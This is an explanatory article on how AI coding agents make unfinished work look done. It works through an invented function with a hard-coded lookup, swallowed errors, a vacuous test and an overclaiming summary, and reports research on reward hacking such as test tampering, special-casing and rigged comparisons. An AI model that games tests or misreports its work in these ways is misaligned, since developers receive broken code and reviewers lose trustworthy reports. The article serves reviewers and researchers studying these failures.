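# When AI-written code looks better than it is: comments, clean structure, passing tests and the shortcuts they can hide

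## What a reviewer is shown when an AI agent submits code

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, reads a project's existing code, edits files, runs commands and submits the result. Anthropic's *Overview* of its product Claude Code gives much the same definition. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a rival product that works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests. It can then propose its changes to the project.

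Before a project accepts an agent's changes, someone reviews them. The reviewer sees the code and its comments, some tests, the test results and a written summary of the work. The agent may have produced nearly all of this, and every item can look sound even when the code does not do its job.

### An invented change

The change that follows is fictitious. A project has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts durations users write in a settings file, such as "45s" or "2h", into a number of seconds. It can read only one number with one unit. A developer asks a coding agent to make it accept combined durations such as "1h30m" and raise an error on malformed text, which means stopping and reporting the problem to the code that called the function.

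The request comes with three tests, small pieces of code that each run the function on a chosen input and check the output. They check that "1h30m" gives 5400, "45s" gives 45 and "2h" gives 7200. These are visible tests, meaning the agent can read them while it works.

The agent submits this version:

```python
# Common duration values, precomputed for fast and reliable lookup.
COMMON_DURATIONS = {
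    "1h30m": 5400,  # one hour and thirty minutes
}
UNIT_SECONDS = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}

def parse_duration(text):
    """Convert a duration such as "45s" or "1h30m" to seconds."""
    try:
        if text in COMMON_DURATIONS:
            return COMMON_DURATIONS[text]
        number, unit = re.fullmatch(r"(\d+)([hms])", text).groups()
        return int(number) * UNIT_SECONDS[unit]
    except Exception:
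        # Handle malformed input gracefully.
        return 0
```

`COMMON_DURATIONS` is a Python dictionary, a lookup table that pairs a text with its answer, and it has one entry. The line with `re.fullmatch` checks whether the whole text matches a pattern, which is some digits followed by a single h, m or s. The original function used the same pattern. If anything goes wrong in the lines between `try` and `except`, Python skips to the last line, which returns 0.

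The agent also adds a test of its own:

```python
def test_other_combined_durations():
    assert parse_duration("2h15m") is not None
```

And it writes a description for the reviewer:

> Adds full support for combined durations such as "1h30m", with graceful error handling for malformed input. Includes comprehensive tests. All tests pass.

The last sentence is true. All four tests pass, but the function cannot read any combined duration except the one the developer happened to put in a test.

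### Why every test passes

| Input | What the developer wants | What the function returns | What the test checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" | 5400 | 5400 | equals 5400 | pass |
| "45s" | 45 | 45 | equals 45 | pass |
| "2h" | 7200 | 7200 | equals 7200 | pass |
| "2h15m" | 8100 | 0 | is not `None` | pass |
| "soon" | an error | 0 | no test | none |

The function gets the first answer by looking up the whole string in the dictionary, without working out that "1h" means 3600 seconds and "30m" another 1800. The strings "45s" and "2h" are not in the dictionary, so they go on to the old pattern, which always matched them.

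With "2h15m", the function also finds nothing in the table and tries the pattern. The pattern accepts "2h" but then requires the text to end, so the remaining "15m" prevents a match. When the next step tries to read the parts of the nonexistent match, Python raises an error. The catch-all intercepts it, and the function returns 0. The right answer is 2 × 3600 + 15 × 60, or 8100.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and the oracle, which decides whether that output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up. The oracle is harder because it requires knowing what counts as correct. For example, if a function meant to recognise leap years returns "false" for 1900, the test can judge that answer only if somebody already knew that 1900 was not a leap year.

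The oracle in each of the developer's three tests is an exact number that somebody worked out from the meaning of the notation, while the agent's test accepts anything except `None`. `None` is Python's marker for the absence of a value, so 0 passes, as would any other number. No text a user could type would make the agent's test fail, because the function always returns a number. A useful test would have checked that "2h15m" gives 8100, and that test would have failed.

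The function handles the second half of the request worse. Given the text "soon", it should raise an error, but it returns 0, and no test covers this case. Since 0 is also the correct result for "0s", the rest of the program can't tell a failed reading from a real zero. If a user sets a time limit of "2h15m", the program might cancel every job immediately, with no message explaining why.

A change like this is a shortcut. It makes the task look finished without doing what the developer asked, and the agent does not disclose what is missing.

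### What the reviewer can see at a glance

A surface signal is a feature that a reviewer can see without working out what the code does. The example has three, and each usually indicates something about how the code behaves.

The comments are fluent and mostly accurate. One hour and thirty minutes is 5400 seconds, and the function does convert both durations in the sentence that documents it. But the phrase "common duration values" is misleading. It suggests a table that speeds up frequent cases on top of a general method, and the function has no general method for combined durations. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so it can't detect the mismatch.

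The code is also tidy, with clearly named constants at the top, a short function and one place for handling errors. Readers tend to take this kind of order as a sign that the author has thought the problem through. This code is well organized, but it solves a smaller problem than the one the developer set.

The reviewer also sees a green test run (testing tools conventionally show a pass in green). The run established that the function gives the right numbers for three particular texts and gives some number, right or wrong, for a fourth. That doesn't establish that the function handles durations correctly, which is what a reviewer would like to know.

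It would be a mistake to call these signals worthless. Code that passes its tests is usually better than code that fails them, and clear layout helps a careful reader find errors. In this very example the neat dictionary makes it easy to notice that the table of "common" values has one entry. The trouble is that a working version would show much the same features:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
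    """Convert a duration such as "45s" or "1h30m" to seconds."""
    match = re.fullmatch(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?(?:(\d+)s)?", text)
    if not text or not match:
        raise ValueError(f"malformed duration: {text!r}")
    hours, minutes, seconds = (int(part or 0) for part in match.groups())
    return hours * 3600 + minutes * 60 + seconds
```

This version reads optional hours, minutes and seconds, in that order, and adds them up. It returns 8100 for "2h15m" and raises an error for "soon". It passes the same four tests and has the same descriptive sentence at the top, so a reviewer can't use either to tell it from the faulty version. If anything, it looks less finished, because it uses a dense pattern with no comments to explain it.

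### How a change gets approved

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what the reviewer finds there: the description and discussion, the commits (saved steps of the work, each with a short message), the status of automated tests and other checks, and the changed files. The changed files appear as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends going through the diff one file at a time, then approving the pull request or asking for changes.

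The program's behaviour depends on the diff. The agent's account of its work is separate and consists of the description, the commit messages, the comments in the code and any closing summary. Comments appear in the diff, but they count as part of the account because they don't affect what the program does.

Google describes its code review process in a published chapter. The author uploads the change with a description, and the reviewing tool computes the diff. The reviewer comments and the author revises, and they may repeat this several times before the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, and most changes have exactly one reviewer. The reviewer should give first feedback within 24 working hours. The mark certifies, among other things, that the code "does what the author claims it does".

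That wording matters for the invented change. A reviewer who checks the code against the agent's description, instead of the developer's request, will find that they match: the agent described the error handling as graceful, and the code has a block that swallows errors under a comment that also calls this graceful. The mismatch shows up only when the reviewer goes back to the request, which asked for the function to raise an error.

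Reviewers have good reasons to start from the description. A diff shows what changed but often not why, and a person with a queue of reviews needs to know where to look. Google's *Navigating a CL in review* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's word for a change) tells reviewers to read the description first, then the main files, then the rest. People submitting changes, in turn, learn to write descriptions that can stand alone. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* asks for a summary that lets readers grasp the major changes without reading the whole CL. *Writing good descriptions*, from the code review tool Review Board, goes further, saying that another person should understand the problem and the solution "without ever seeing the code". Chromium's *Respectful Changes*, advice for contributors to the open-source browser project, calls the description the first impression that a change makes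 on reviewers.

All of this works as long as authors disclose the weak points. In its guide to descriptions, Google asks them to mention any shortcomings of their approach and to reread the description before submitting in case the code has changed. The agent's description of `parse_duration` mentions no shortcomings, so a reader who trusts the convention will conclude that there are none.

Reviewers can come to trust tests in a similar way. Google suggests that it can sometimes help to read the tests before the main code, since they give an idea of what the change is supposed to do. A reviewer who does this with the invented change will see "2h15m" among the tested inputs and could easily conclude that the function handles it. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, says that developers are usually expected to have tested their changes adequately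 themselves. For brand-new code, Google's chapter adds that the reviewer should make sure the tests fail when the code's assumptions change, a requirement the agent's fourth test would not meet.

### What changes when the author is an agent

Human programmers also write their own descriptions and tests, and some of them cut corners. According to *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently*, a guide from the programming tutorial site Real Python, reviewers have the same duty whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They must confirm that it does what it should and is correct, secure and maintainable. The guide says AI-generated code differs in its volume, the speed at which it arrives and the mix of likely faults. An agent writes code faster than anyone can read it, so the reviewer becomes the bottleneck.

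The way agents work also affects how much a reviewer can infer from a good description or passing tests. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025) explains that when the Copilot agent finishes a task, it writes a summary of its changes into the pull request and can fill in the project's own template. Because the agent can produce a complete, well-organised description with little effort, the description is weak evidence that the code was written with care. Anthropic's *Claude Code* page describes an agent that reads the errors when tests fail, fixes the code and reruns the tests until they all pass. Good programmers do this too, but if agents generally keep going until the tests pass, most of their submissions will arrive with passing tests, including the faulty ones.

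Older practices for reviewing machine-generated changes offer limited help. Google has long used tools that generate edits across its whole codebase, and it encourages reviewers of these edits to keep their comments few and specific to their own code, because engineers have already reviewed the process that generates the edits. A coding agent composes a new solution for each request, so nobody has reviewed in advance how it arrived at `parse_duration`.

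GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, points out that one developer can now start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, while people's capacity to review the results has not grown to match. The faults it lists include code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", for example because a permission check is missing on a path that no test reaches. It also reports that agents act as reviewers in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, so an AI system may well be among the first readers of an AI-written change.

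The invented change raises several questions. How often do agents submit work like it, and what separates a shortcut from an ordinary mistake? How much can a reviewer learn from a passing test run about inputs the tests leave out? Do good comments and tidy structure make people more willing to approve faulty code, and do AI reviewers err in the same direction? How often does an agent's description of its change not match the diff? Which tests and inspections would have exposed the problem in `parse_duration`, and how can a reviewer check each of an agent's claims against the code?

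## What counts as a shortcut, and how often agents take one

The faulty `parse_duration` is a shortcut because it doesn't meet the request but appears to, and the agent didn't disclose the difference.

An accidental bug can seem to meet the same conditions. Suppose an agent writes the correct version of the function but uses `re.match` instead of `re.fullmatch`. `re.match` only requires the pattern to fit the start of the text, and because every part of this pattern is optional, it fits the start of any text. Given "soon", the function finds no hours, minutes or seconds and returns 0. The shortcut also returns 0 for "soon", and neither version warns the developer.

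The bug and the shortcut differ in why the code appears to work. In the buggy version, the code that gets "1h30m" right also gets "2h15m" and thousands of other durations right, whereas the shortcut's dictionary entry handles only "1h30m". A reviewer can tell them apart without guessing at motives by asking what the developer would lose if the suspicious lines were deleted. If the answer is only a passing test or a clean-looking run, the lines are a shortcut.

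Other kinds of incomplete work more clearly fail the conditions for a shortcut. A declared stub is a placeholder labelled as one, such as a function that raises `NotImplementedError` with a description that lists the feature as unfinished. In a justified simplification, the agent leaves something out for a reason and tells the developer. For example, it might not support days because no settings file in the project uses them. Ordinary test-driven work, in which a programmer reads the tests first and reruns them until they pass, ends with code that meets the request. Programmers who work this way sometimes return a constant to pass the first test, which is only a problem if they submit it instead of generalising the code when the second test fails.

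The research literature mostly uses a broader term, reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The measure can be a test or something else, such as running time. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task where the model had to make a program run faster. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part.

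### The main kinds

Special-casing means handling the particular inputs in the tests instead of the general problem. In its simplest form, the agent hard-codes the output:

```python
if text == "1h30m":
    return 5400
```

Real cases can be more elaborate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report on abilities and safety tests released with the models, describes a task where one test wrongly required the program to reject the version number "2.3.4.5". Opus 4 wrote code that checked for that exact text, then inspected the call stack, Python's record of which functions are running, to see whether the faulty test had made the call. If it had, the code raised the error the test expected.

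*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports other tricks with the same purpose, which models used on coding tasks built so that no honest solution can pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that counts as equal to any string, so a test could compare it with two different strings and pass both times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that made a function give a different answer the second time the test called it.

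An agent can also leave the program alone and weaken the test, skip it or delete it. In a diff, a weakened test might look like this:

```diff
- assert parse_duration("2h15m") == 8100
+ assert parse_duration("2h15m") is not None
```

In one task, Zhong and colleagues explicitly told Sonnet 3.7 not to modify the tests. It changed `is not` to `is` in a test, which reversed the check, and added comments arguing that the original line was wrong. The comments were correct, because the researchers had broken that test on purpose, but the model's instructions were to stop and report a flawed test.

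Swallowed errors and silent fallbacks hide a failure by putting a plausible value in its place, like the 0 that `parse_duration` returns for text it can't read. A weather site that loses its data feed might do this:

```python
except ConnectionError:
    return last_known_temperature
```

Fallbacks are often good design, and the site can reasonably show the old temperature if it labels it as old. A fallback becomes a shortcut when the rest of the program, or the user, can't tell the substitute from a real result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports similar behavior during training, when the model sometimes made up missing input data and continued as though someone had supplied it.

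A stub behind a finished interface has the right name, takes the right input and reports success, but doesn't do the work:

```python
def save_settings(settings):
    return {"status": "saved"}
```

This function writes nothing to disk, but it will pass a test that checks only the returned status. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 for a function that lays out text on a console screen, the model produced something between a stub and special-casing. One test contradicted the written requirements, so Opus 4 made the function end by returning a `TestCompatibleCanvas` object, which returned text prepared in advance.

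The last kind is the vacuous test, one that would pass even if the code it names were wrong. The agent's own test of "2h15m" was one, and so is this test of `save_settings`:

```python
def test_save_settings():
    assert save_settings({"theme": "dark"})["status"] == "saved"
```

Anthropic lists overly permissive tests among the reward hacks it saw from Opus 4. A test that checks nothing doesn't damage the program, but it shows the reviewer one more pass. People write weak tests too, usually through haste, so a single weak test is poor evidence of reward hacking.

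### What two research teams count

Two reports from 2026 classify and count shortcuts, but they differ on what counts as one. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team ran an automated review of records of a coding agent's attempts at training tasks, including its commands, the files it opened and its edits. The agent passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts.

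| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The percentages count what the team calls "hacking-susceptible" behaviours, not proven cheating. Most of these behaviours go with a below-average pass rate. The team attributes this to its earlier work on closing leaks in the tasks, such as removing later commits from a project's history. Agents may also use these methods mainly when a task is going badly, and the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Fetching the finished solution is the clear exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average.

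Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when an agent's patch passes the tests but the agent didn't reach it through legitimate debugging. They don't count ordinary false positives, where a wrong solution passes only because the tests are incomplete or don't match the task. The `re.match` bug would be one of these.

If shortcuts are defined by how an agent reached its solution, some correct work counts as a shortcut too. For example, an agent might find a project's official fix online and apply it. Copying the answer this way invalidates a benchmark score and reinforces the wrong behavior in training, but a developer who just wanted the bug fixed may be happy with the result. Under the three conditions, copying the fix isn't a shortcut unless the developer had ruled out copying or the agent presented the fix as its own.

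*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on training a small coding agent, counted hacking in two stages. A simple pattern search flagged 21.3% of attempts for signs such as looking at earlier commits or editing a test file. Three AI judges then voted on the flagged attempts and confirmed hacking in about 2.5% of all attempts. The most common confirmed type was weakening a test that counts towards the score, which never worked because the system overwrote any altered tests before scoring.

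Kim and colleagues did not count looking at history or touching a test file as a shortcut in itself, and they dismissed almost nine in ten of the attempts their pattern search flagged. They also distinguished attempted shortcuts from successful ones. The pattern search alone would have given a rate more than eight times as high for the same agent on the same tasks. I would distrust any comparison between two published rates that doesn't first compare what each team counted.

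### Hard cases

When a developer writes only "make these tests pass", the function's name and the surrounding project usually still show what the code is for. A function named `parse_duration`, in a project where users type durations, is supposed to parse durations. Hardly anyone wants one that recognises only three strings, even though a lookup table would satisfy the literal request. If the name and project leave the purpose open, the tests are the only specification, so the first condition fails and the lookup table is not a shortcut. In either case, the agent could resolve the question by telling the developer in one sentence that the function handles only the listed inputs.

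Sometimes the tests are wrong. Anthropic asked its models to write a function that computes integrals and gave them four tests, one of which required an incorrect value (0.152621 instead of about 0.8427). Opus 4 wrote a correct general method, then added a special case that forced the wrong value. In its closing summary, the model told the user that the last test appeared to have an incorrect expected value and that it had included a special case to make the test pass. The code is bad because the function now returns a wrong answer for a common input. But the user knows about the special case and can remove it, so the third condition isn't met.

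Sonnet 3.7 also mentioned its special cases on this task, but described them as ensuring "exact matching" with the test examples, which makes them sound like a refinement. A reader would learn that special cases existed but not that one of them returned a wrong number. Disclosure has to tell the reader which part of the request is unmet, and it has to appear where the reader will see it. On another task, Opus 4 wrote "This is clearly a hack" in its running commentary and later submitted the hack anyway. A reviewer who sees only the pull request would not see that remark.

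An agent takes a shortcut when it writes code that handles the tested cases and little else. Reading the test file first is fine if the agent then solves the general problem. Programmers read tests to learn what a project expects, and the visible tests in the invented change were part of the request.

A test edit can also have no effect because the original tests are restored, as happened with all the confirmed attempts that Kim and colleagues found. The edit is then unnecessary if the program is correct, and if the program is wrong, it fails the restored test and no longer looks finished. Neither outcome is a shortcut under the three conditions, but the attempt still matters because an ordinary project may have nothing that restores the original tests. Some test edits are necessary. If an old test required `parse_duration("1h30m")` to raise an error, the developer's request made that test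 obsolete, and an agent that left it alone would not have finished the job.

### Whether intent matters

The three conditions describe only a change and the account given of it. They leave out the agent's intent partly because the reviewer can't see it, and partly because the job with the "2h15m" time limit gets cancelled whether the agent meant to deceive or was confused.

It can be hard to tell what a model intended, even with the full record. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the model had to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but an altered test required the program to prefer the outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. The researchers say it is unclear whether the model made up that justification or misunderstood the task.

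There are also good reasons to consider whether an agent knew it was taking a shortcut. Mistakes and knowing deception call for different remedies. Better tests will catch many mistakes, but an agent that knowingly games its tests may find a way to game the better ones too. An agent that knowingly concealed one gap may also conceal others in the future. Sometimes there is explicit written evidence that the agent knew, such as "This is clearly a hack".

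A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its intent, though. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found signs that the model represented what it was doing as a rule violation or as concealment, even where its written reasoning gave no clear indication. I think defining a shortcut by what the agent did is right for someone deciding whether to merge a change, because the definition depends on things the reviewer can check. Intent matters more to the people who train the models.

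### How training on test results can reward shortcuts

Coding agents learn partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Kim and colleagues' method shows how a shortcut benefits from this. They collect eight attempts at each task and compute an "advantage" for each one:

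advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt's choices more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. (The team also marks down very long successful attempts, which I leave aside.)

Suppose two of the eight attempts solve the task properly, one passes by special-casing the tests, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each of the three passing attempts, including the one that special-cased the tests, gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.48, or about 1.3.

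If a task is too hard for the model, seven attempts might fail and one might pass by special-casing. The average then falls to 0.125, the standard deviation falls to about 0.33, and the shortcut's advantage rises to about 2.6. So the shortcut gets the most encouragement on tasks the model can't yet solve, because no honest attempt passes.

Faulty tests have the same effect. If a test contradicts the instructions, honest solutions score 0 and only an attempt that games the test scores 1. Wang and colleagues found such tasks in their own training material, including tests that required a typo in the output. Low-quality tasks were much more common among tasks that a model never solved.

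A shortcut has to pass the tests for any of this to happen. Kim and colleagues hid the newly written scoring tests from the agent and overwrote any tests it altered. Confirmed shortcut attempts stayed at or below 3% while the agent's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

Wang and colleagues trained one version of a model on test results alone, and another with a monitor that read each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. They tested both on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks from open-source projects. The model trained without the monitor passed cleanly in 40.2% of attempts and passed using flagged steps in another 28.6%. The model trained with it passed cleanly in 60.5% of attempts and used flagged steps to pass in 0.6%.

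The total pass rate, including both clean and flagged passes, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. Someone who looked only at test results would have picked the model that took more shortcuts. But the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it didn't recognise would count as a clean pass. The researchers tried to limit this by adding new patterns to the monitor during training.

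### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Counting shortcuts normally requires someone to judge each submission. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. Their "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, so a test that required `f(2)` to equal 4 now requires 5. Their "conflicting" version keeps the original line and adds the false one, so `f(2)` has to equal both 4 and 5. They instruct the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a flawed one. Any pass therefore implies that the agent departed from the specification, so the right score is zero.

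An AI model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each test against the project's real fix and against an empty change, and discarded any that either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. The researchers also made 103 tasks in each version from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The same model can therefore seem to game tests often or almost never, depending on the setting. Agents with more tools generally gamed the tests more, and on SWE-bench agents did so more often when the original task was easy.

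Models from different developers took different shortcuts. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 mixed test edits with special-casing, rigged comparisons and hidden counters. Making the tests read-only therefore helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests brought the violation rate close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the normal tasks.

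Prompt wording made a large difference on the simpler problems. When the prompt asked only for an implementation of the specification and forbade changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both gamed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest prompt cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention helped more there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

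I have two reservations about reading these figures as rates of shortcuts. The benchmark counts a pass whether or not the agent disclosed how it passed, so it measures the first two conditions but not the third. And in a large project with a loosely worded request, an agent might read a single altered test as clarifying what the developer wants. That explanation doesn't fit the conflicting version, where the tests contradict each other, so the 54% is stronger evidence of shortcuts than the 76%. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

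### What Anthropic reports for its own models

In a similar test for the 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote coding tasks that resembled real user requests but contained a hidden obstacle, such as a bug in a test or a missing software component. An automated classifier then labeled each output according to whether the model had hacked the task. Anthropic ran the tasks once with no special instructions and once with instructions to write a general solution without hard-coding, along with an invitation to report a faulty test. It introduced another impossible-task evaluation with Claude Opus 4.6 and used it again for Mythos Preview.

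| Model | Evaluation | No added instruction | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The 2025 rows use corrected figures. Anthropic first gave 5% for Opus 4 with the added instruction and later raised it to 19%, so some sources may still give the lower number. The 2026 percentages come from *Reward Hacking*, the unofficial summary. Anthropic's text confirms the two conditions and that Mythos Preview hacked less than all of Anthropic's earlier models in both, although its chart caption describes the rates as only "slightly lower". The 2025 and 2026 evaluations differ, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Sonnet 4 at following the instruction.

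Newer models take shortcuts less often within each evaluation, and the drop from Sonnet 3.7 to the Claude 4 models is large. The added instruction made no useful difference to Sonnet 3.7 but cut Sonnet 4's shortcut rate to a seventh of what it was.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on impossible tasks, so it doesn't extend the series. It reports that during training the model sometimes edited or deleted tests in order to pass, but it gives no rate. In simulated conversations and coding sessions, Opus 5 was substantially better than recent models at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. Under the third condition, a gap the agent admits to counts as unfinished work, not a shortcut.

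### Why these are not rates in ordinary work

On an impossible task, the agent can only fail, report the problem or game the tests. Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that finds it doesn't need a shortcut. Suppose 4 in every 100 of a team's tasks have a faulty test that no honest solution can pass, and an agent games half of those. The agent would then game 2 in every 100 tasks because of faulty tests, even though its rate on impossible tasks is 50%.

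Models also take shortcuts on tasks that can be solved. To measure this for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic picked difficult coding problems that had reasonable solutions but on which Sonnet 3.7 had tended to special-case. The classifier flagged 44% of Sonnet 3.7's solutions, 9% of Opus 4's and 4% of Sonnet 4's. When Anthropic ran the solutions through tests hidden from the model, the hack rates were 23%, 13% and 12% respectively. The hidden tests gave a lower rate than the classifier for Sonnet 3.7 and higher rates for the other two, partly, I suspect, because an ordinary bug can fail a hidden test and a solution with a special case can also contain a sound general method. These rates are far below those on impossible tasks, but they probably still overstate how often the models take shortcuts in everyday work, because Anthropic chose problems that tended to provoke the behaviour.

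The experimental setup also affects the rates. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, which raised the average rate across all the models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. But their main results use a strict prompt they developed to discourage gaming. The rates were higher under looser prompts, which are closer to what developers write when they just ask for a feature and passing tests. Counting passes on impossible tasks also misses error handlers that return 0 in cases no test covers and vacuous tests the agent wrote for itself, both of which were in the invented change.

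## What passing tests do and do not show

All four tests of `parse_duration` passed, and the function was still wrong. A reviewer who infers from passing tests that a change is right makes three assumptions. The first is that the tests cover the whole request and everything that already worked and should keep working. The second is that the test oracles are right, so a pass means the output is correct. The third is that nobody fitted the code to those particular tests.

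The invented change breaks all three because no test covers malformed text, the oracle accepts any number, and a dictionary entry was made for one test.

### The arithmetic of a green run

Suppose a function gives the wrong answer for 5% of the inputs that users type, and a tester tries it on 20 inputs picked at random. Each test passes with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 pass is

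0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The faulty function has more than a one-in-three chance of passing every test. The tester would need 59 random tests to bring that chance below 5%. For a function that is wrong on only 1% of inputs, the tester would need 299.

This calculation doesn't apply to code that an agent has fitted to tests it can see, because that code passes those tests however badly it works elsewhere.

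| Share of inputs the code gets wrong | Chance of passing 20 random tests | Chance of passing 20 tests the code was fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 100% |
| 5% | 36% | 100% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 100% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 100% |

The difference matters most to someone who reviews many changes. Imagine 100 submissions, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong on 5% of inputs. With 20 random tests, all 70 correct submissions pass, and so do about 11 of the faulty ones. The faulty share is therefore 13% among the submissions that pass, down from 30%. If the 30 faulty submissions are fitted to visible tests instead, all 100 pass and the faulty share stays at 30%. A pass looks the same to the reviewer in both cases, but in the second it doesn't help distinguish correct submissions from faulty ones.

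An agent can fit code to tests without using a lookup table. Suppose it writes one flawed version after another, each wrong on a different 5% of inputs, runs each against the same 20 tests, and submits the first that passes them all. A single version has a 36% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.64^10, or about 99%. Real agents should do better, because they can read the error messages and fix the cause instead of guessing. But the more attempts an agent makes against the same tests, the weaker a final pass is as evidence that the code is correct.

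Programmers don't pick tests at random, which can make a test suite stronger or weaker than the arithmetic suggests. In the invented change, one exact check of a new combined duration would have been enough, because almost every combined duration fails for the same reason. But the tests for "45s" and "2h" run exactly the same lines, so twenty tests like those would be worth about as much as one or two. The number of passing tests is therefore a poor guide, and a reviewer needs to know which kinds of input they cover.

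### When one author writes both the code and the tests

A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will write a function that returns "true" for 1900. If the same programmer then writes a test for 1900, they will make "true" the correct answer. The test will pass, but both the code and the test are wrong because 1900 was not a leap year.

Tests written by the code's own author can pass even when the author misunderstood the request, because they check the code against what the author meant. Suppose two people each independently misread 10% of requests. If one writes the code and the other writes the tests, both misread the request in only 1% of cases. If one person does both jobs, the code and the tests can share a misreading in up to 10% of cases. In practice, a second person helps less than this, because an ambiguous request tends to mislead everyone. The benefit may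 be smaller still when the second author is another copy of the same AI model, which is likely to read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

If the agent in the invented change had thought the developer wanted 0 for malformed text, it could have added a test that expects 0 for "soon". The reviewer would then have seen five passing tests instead of four.

Tests written by the code's author are still useful. They catch mistakes the author didn't intend, such as typing 360 instead of 3,600 for the number of seconds in an hour, and they help later programmers notice when a change accidentally breaks something.

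### An earlier case: tools that repaired programs

Researchers ran into these problems before language models wrote code. Around 2015, automated program repair tools took a faulty program and its tests, then tried small edits until every test passed. Researchers reported that one well-known tool, GenProg, had fixed 55 of 105 defects.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches GenProg had generated for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches produced the right output even on the test inputs. These patches passed because some tests checked only that the program ended without reporting a failure, not what it printed. GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

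The researchers also found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right output on every test input were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Deleting code can stop a crash, and the tests still pass if none of them checks what the deleted code was for. Some patches removed features that users wanted or opened security holes.

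Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that generates patches only by removing functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3 defects, compared with 2 for GenProg. GenProg produced no patches when the team reran it with tests that exposed its earlier mistakes.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured this overfitting directly in the same year. They collected 998 faulty programs from a beginners' programming class and gave each assignment two independent sets of tests. The repair tools used the instructor's tests to produce patches, and the researchers then ran the other set on the patched programs. The median GenProg patch passed 100% of the instructor's tests and 75% of the other set. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break it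 further than to improve it.

The tools' patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tools worked with a fuller set of tests, and when an instructor had written that set from the requirements instead of a program generating it. The students' own fixes were also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. However, the students saw only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, so some of their failures on held-out tests may be ordinary bugs. The programs were also tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines.

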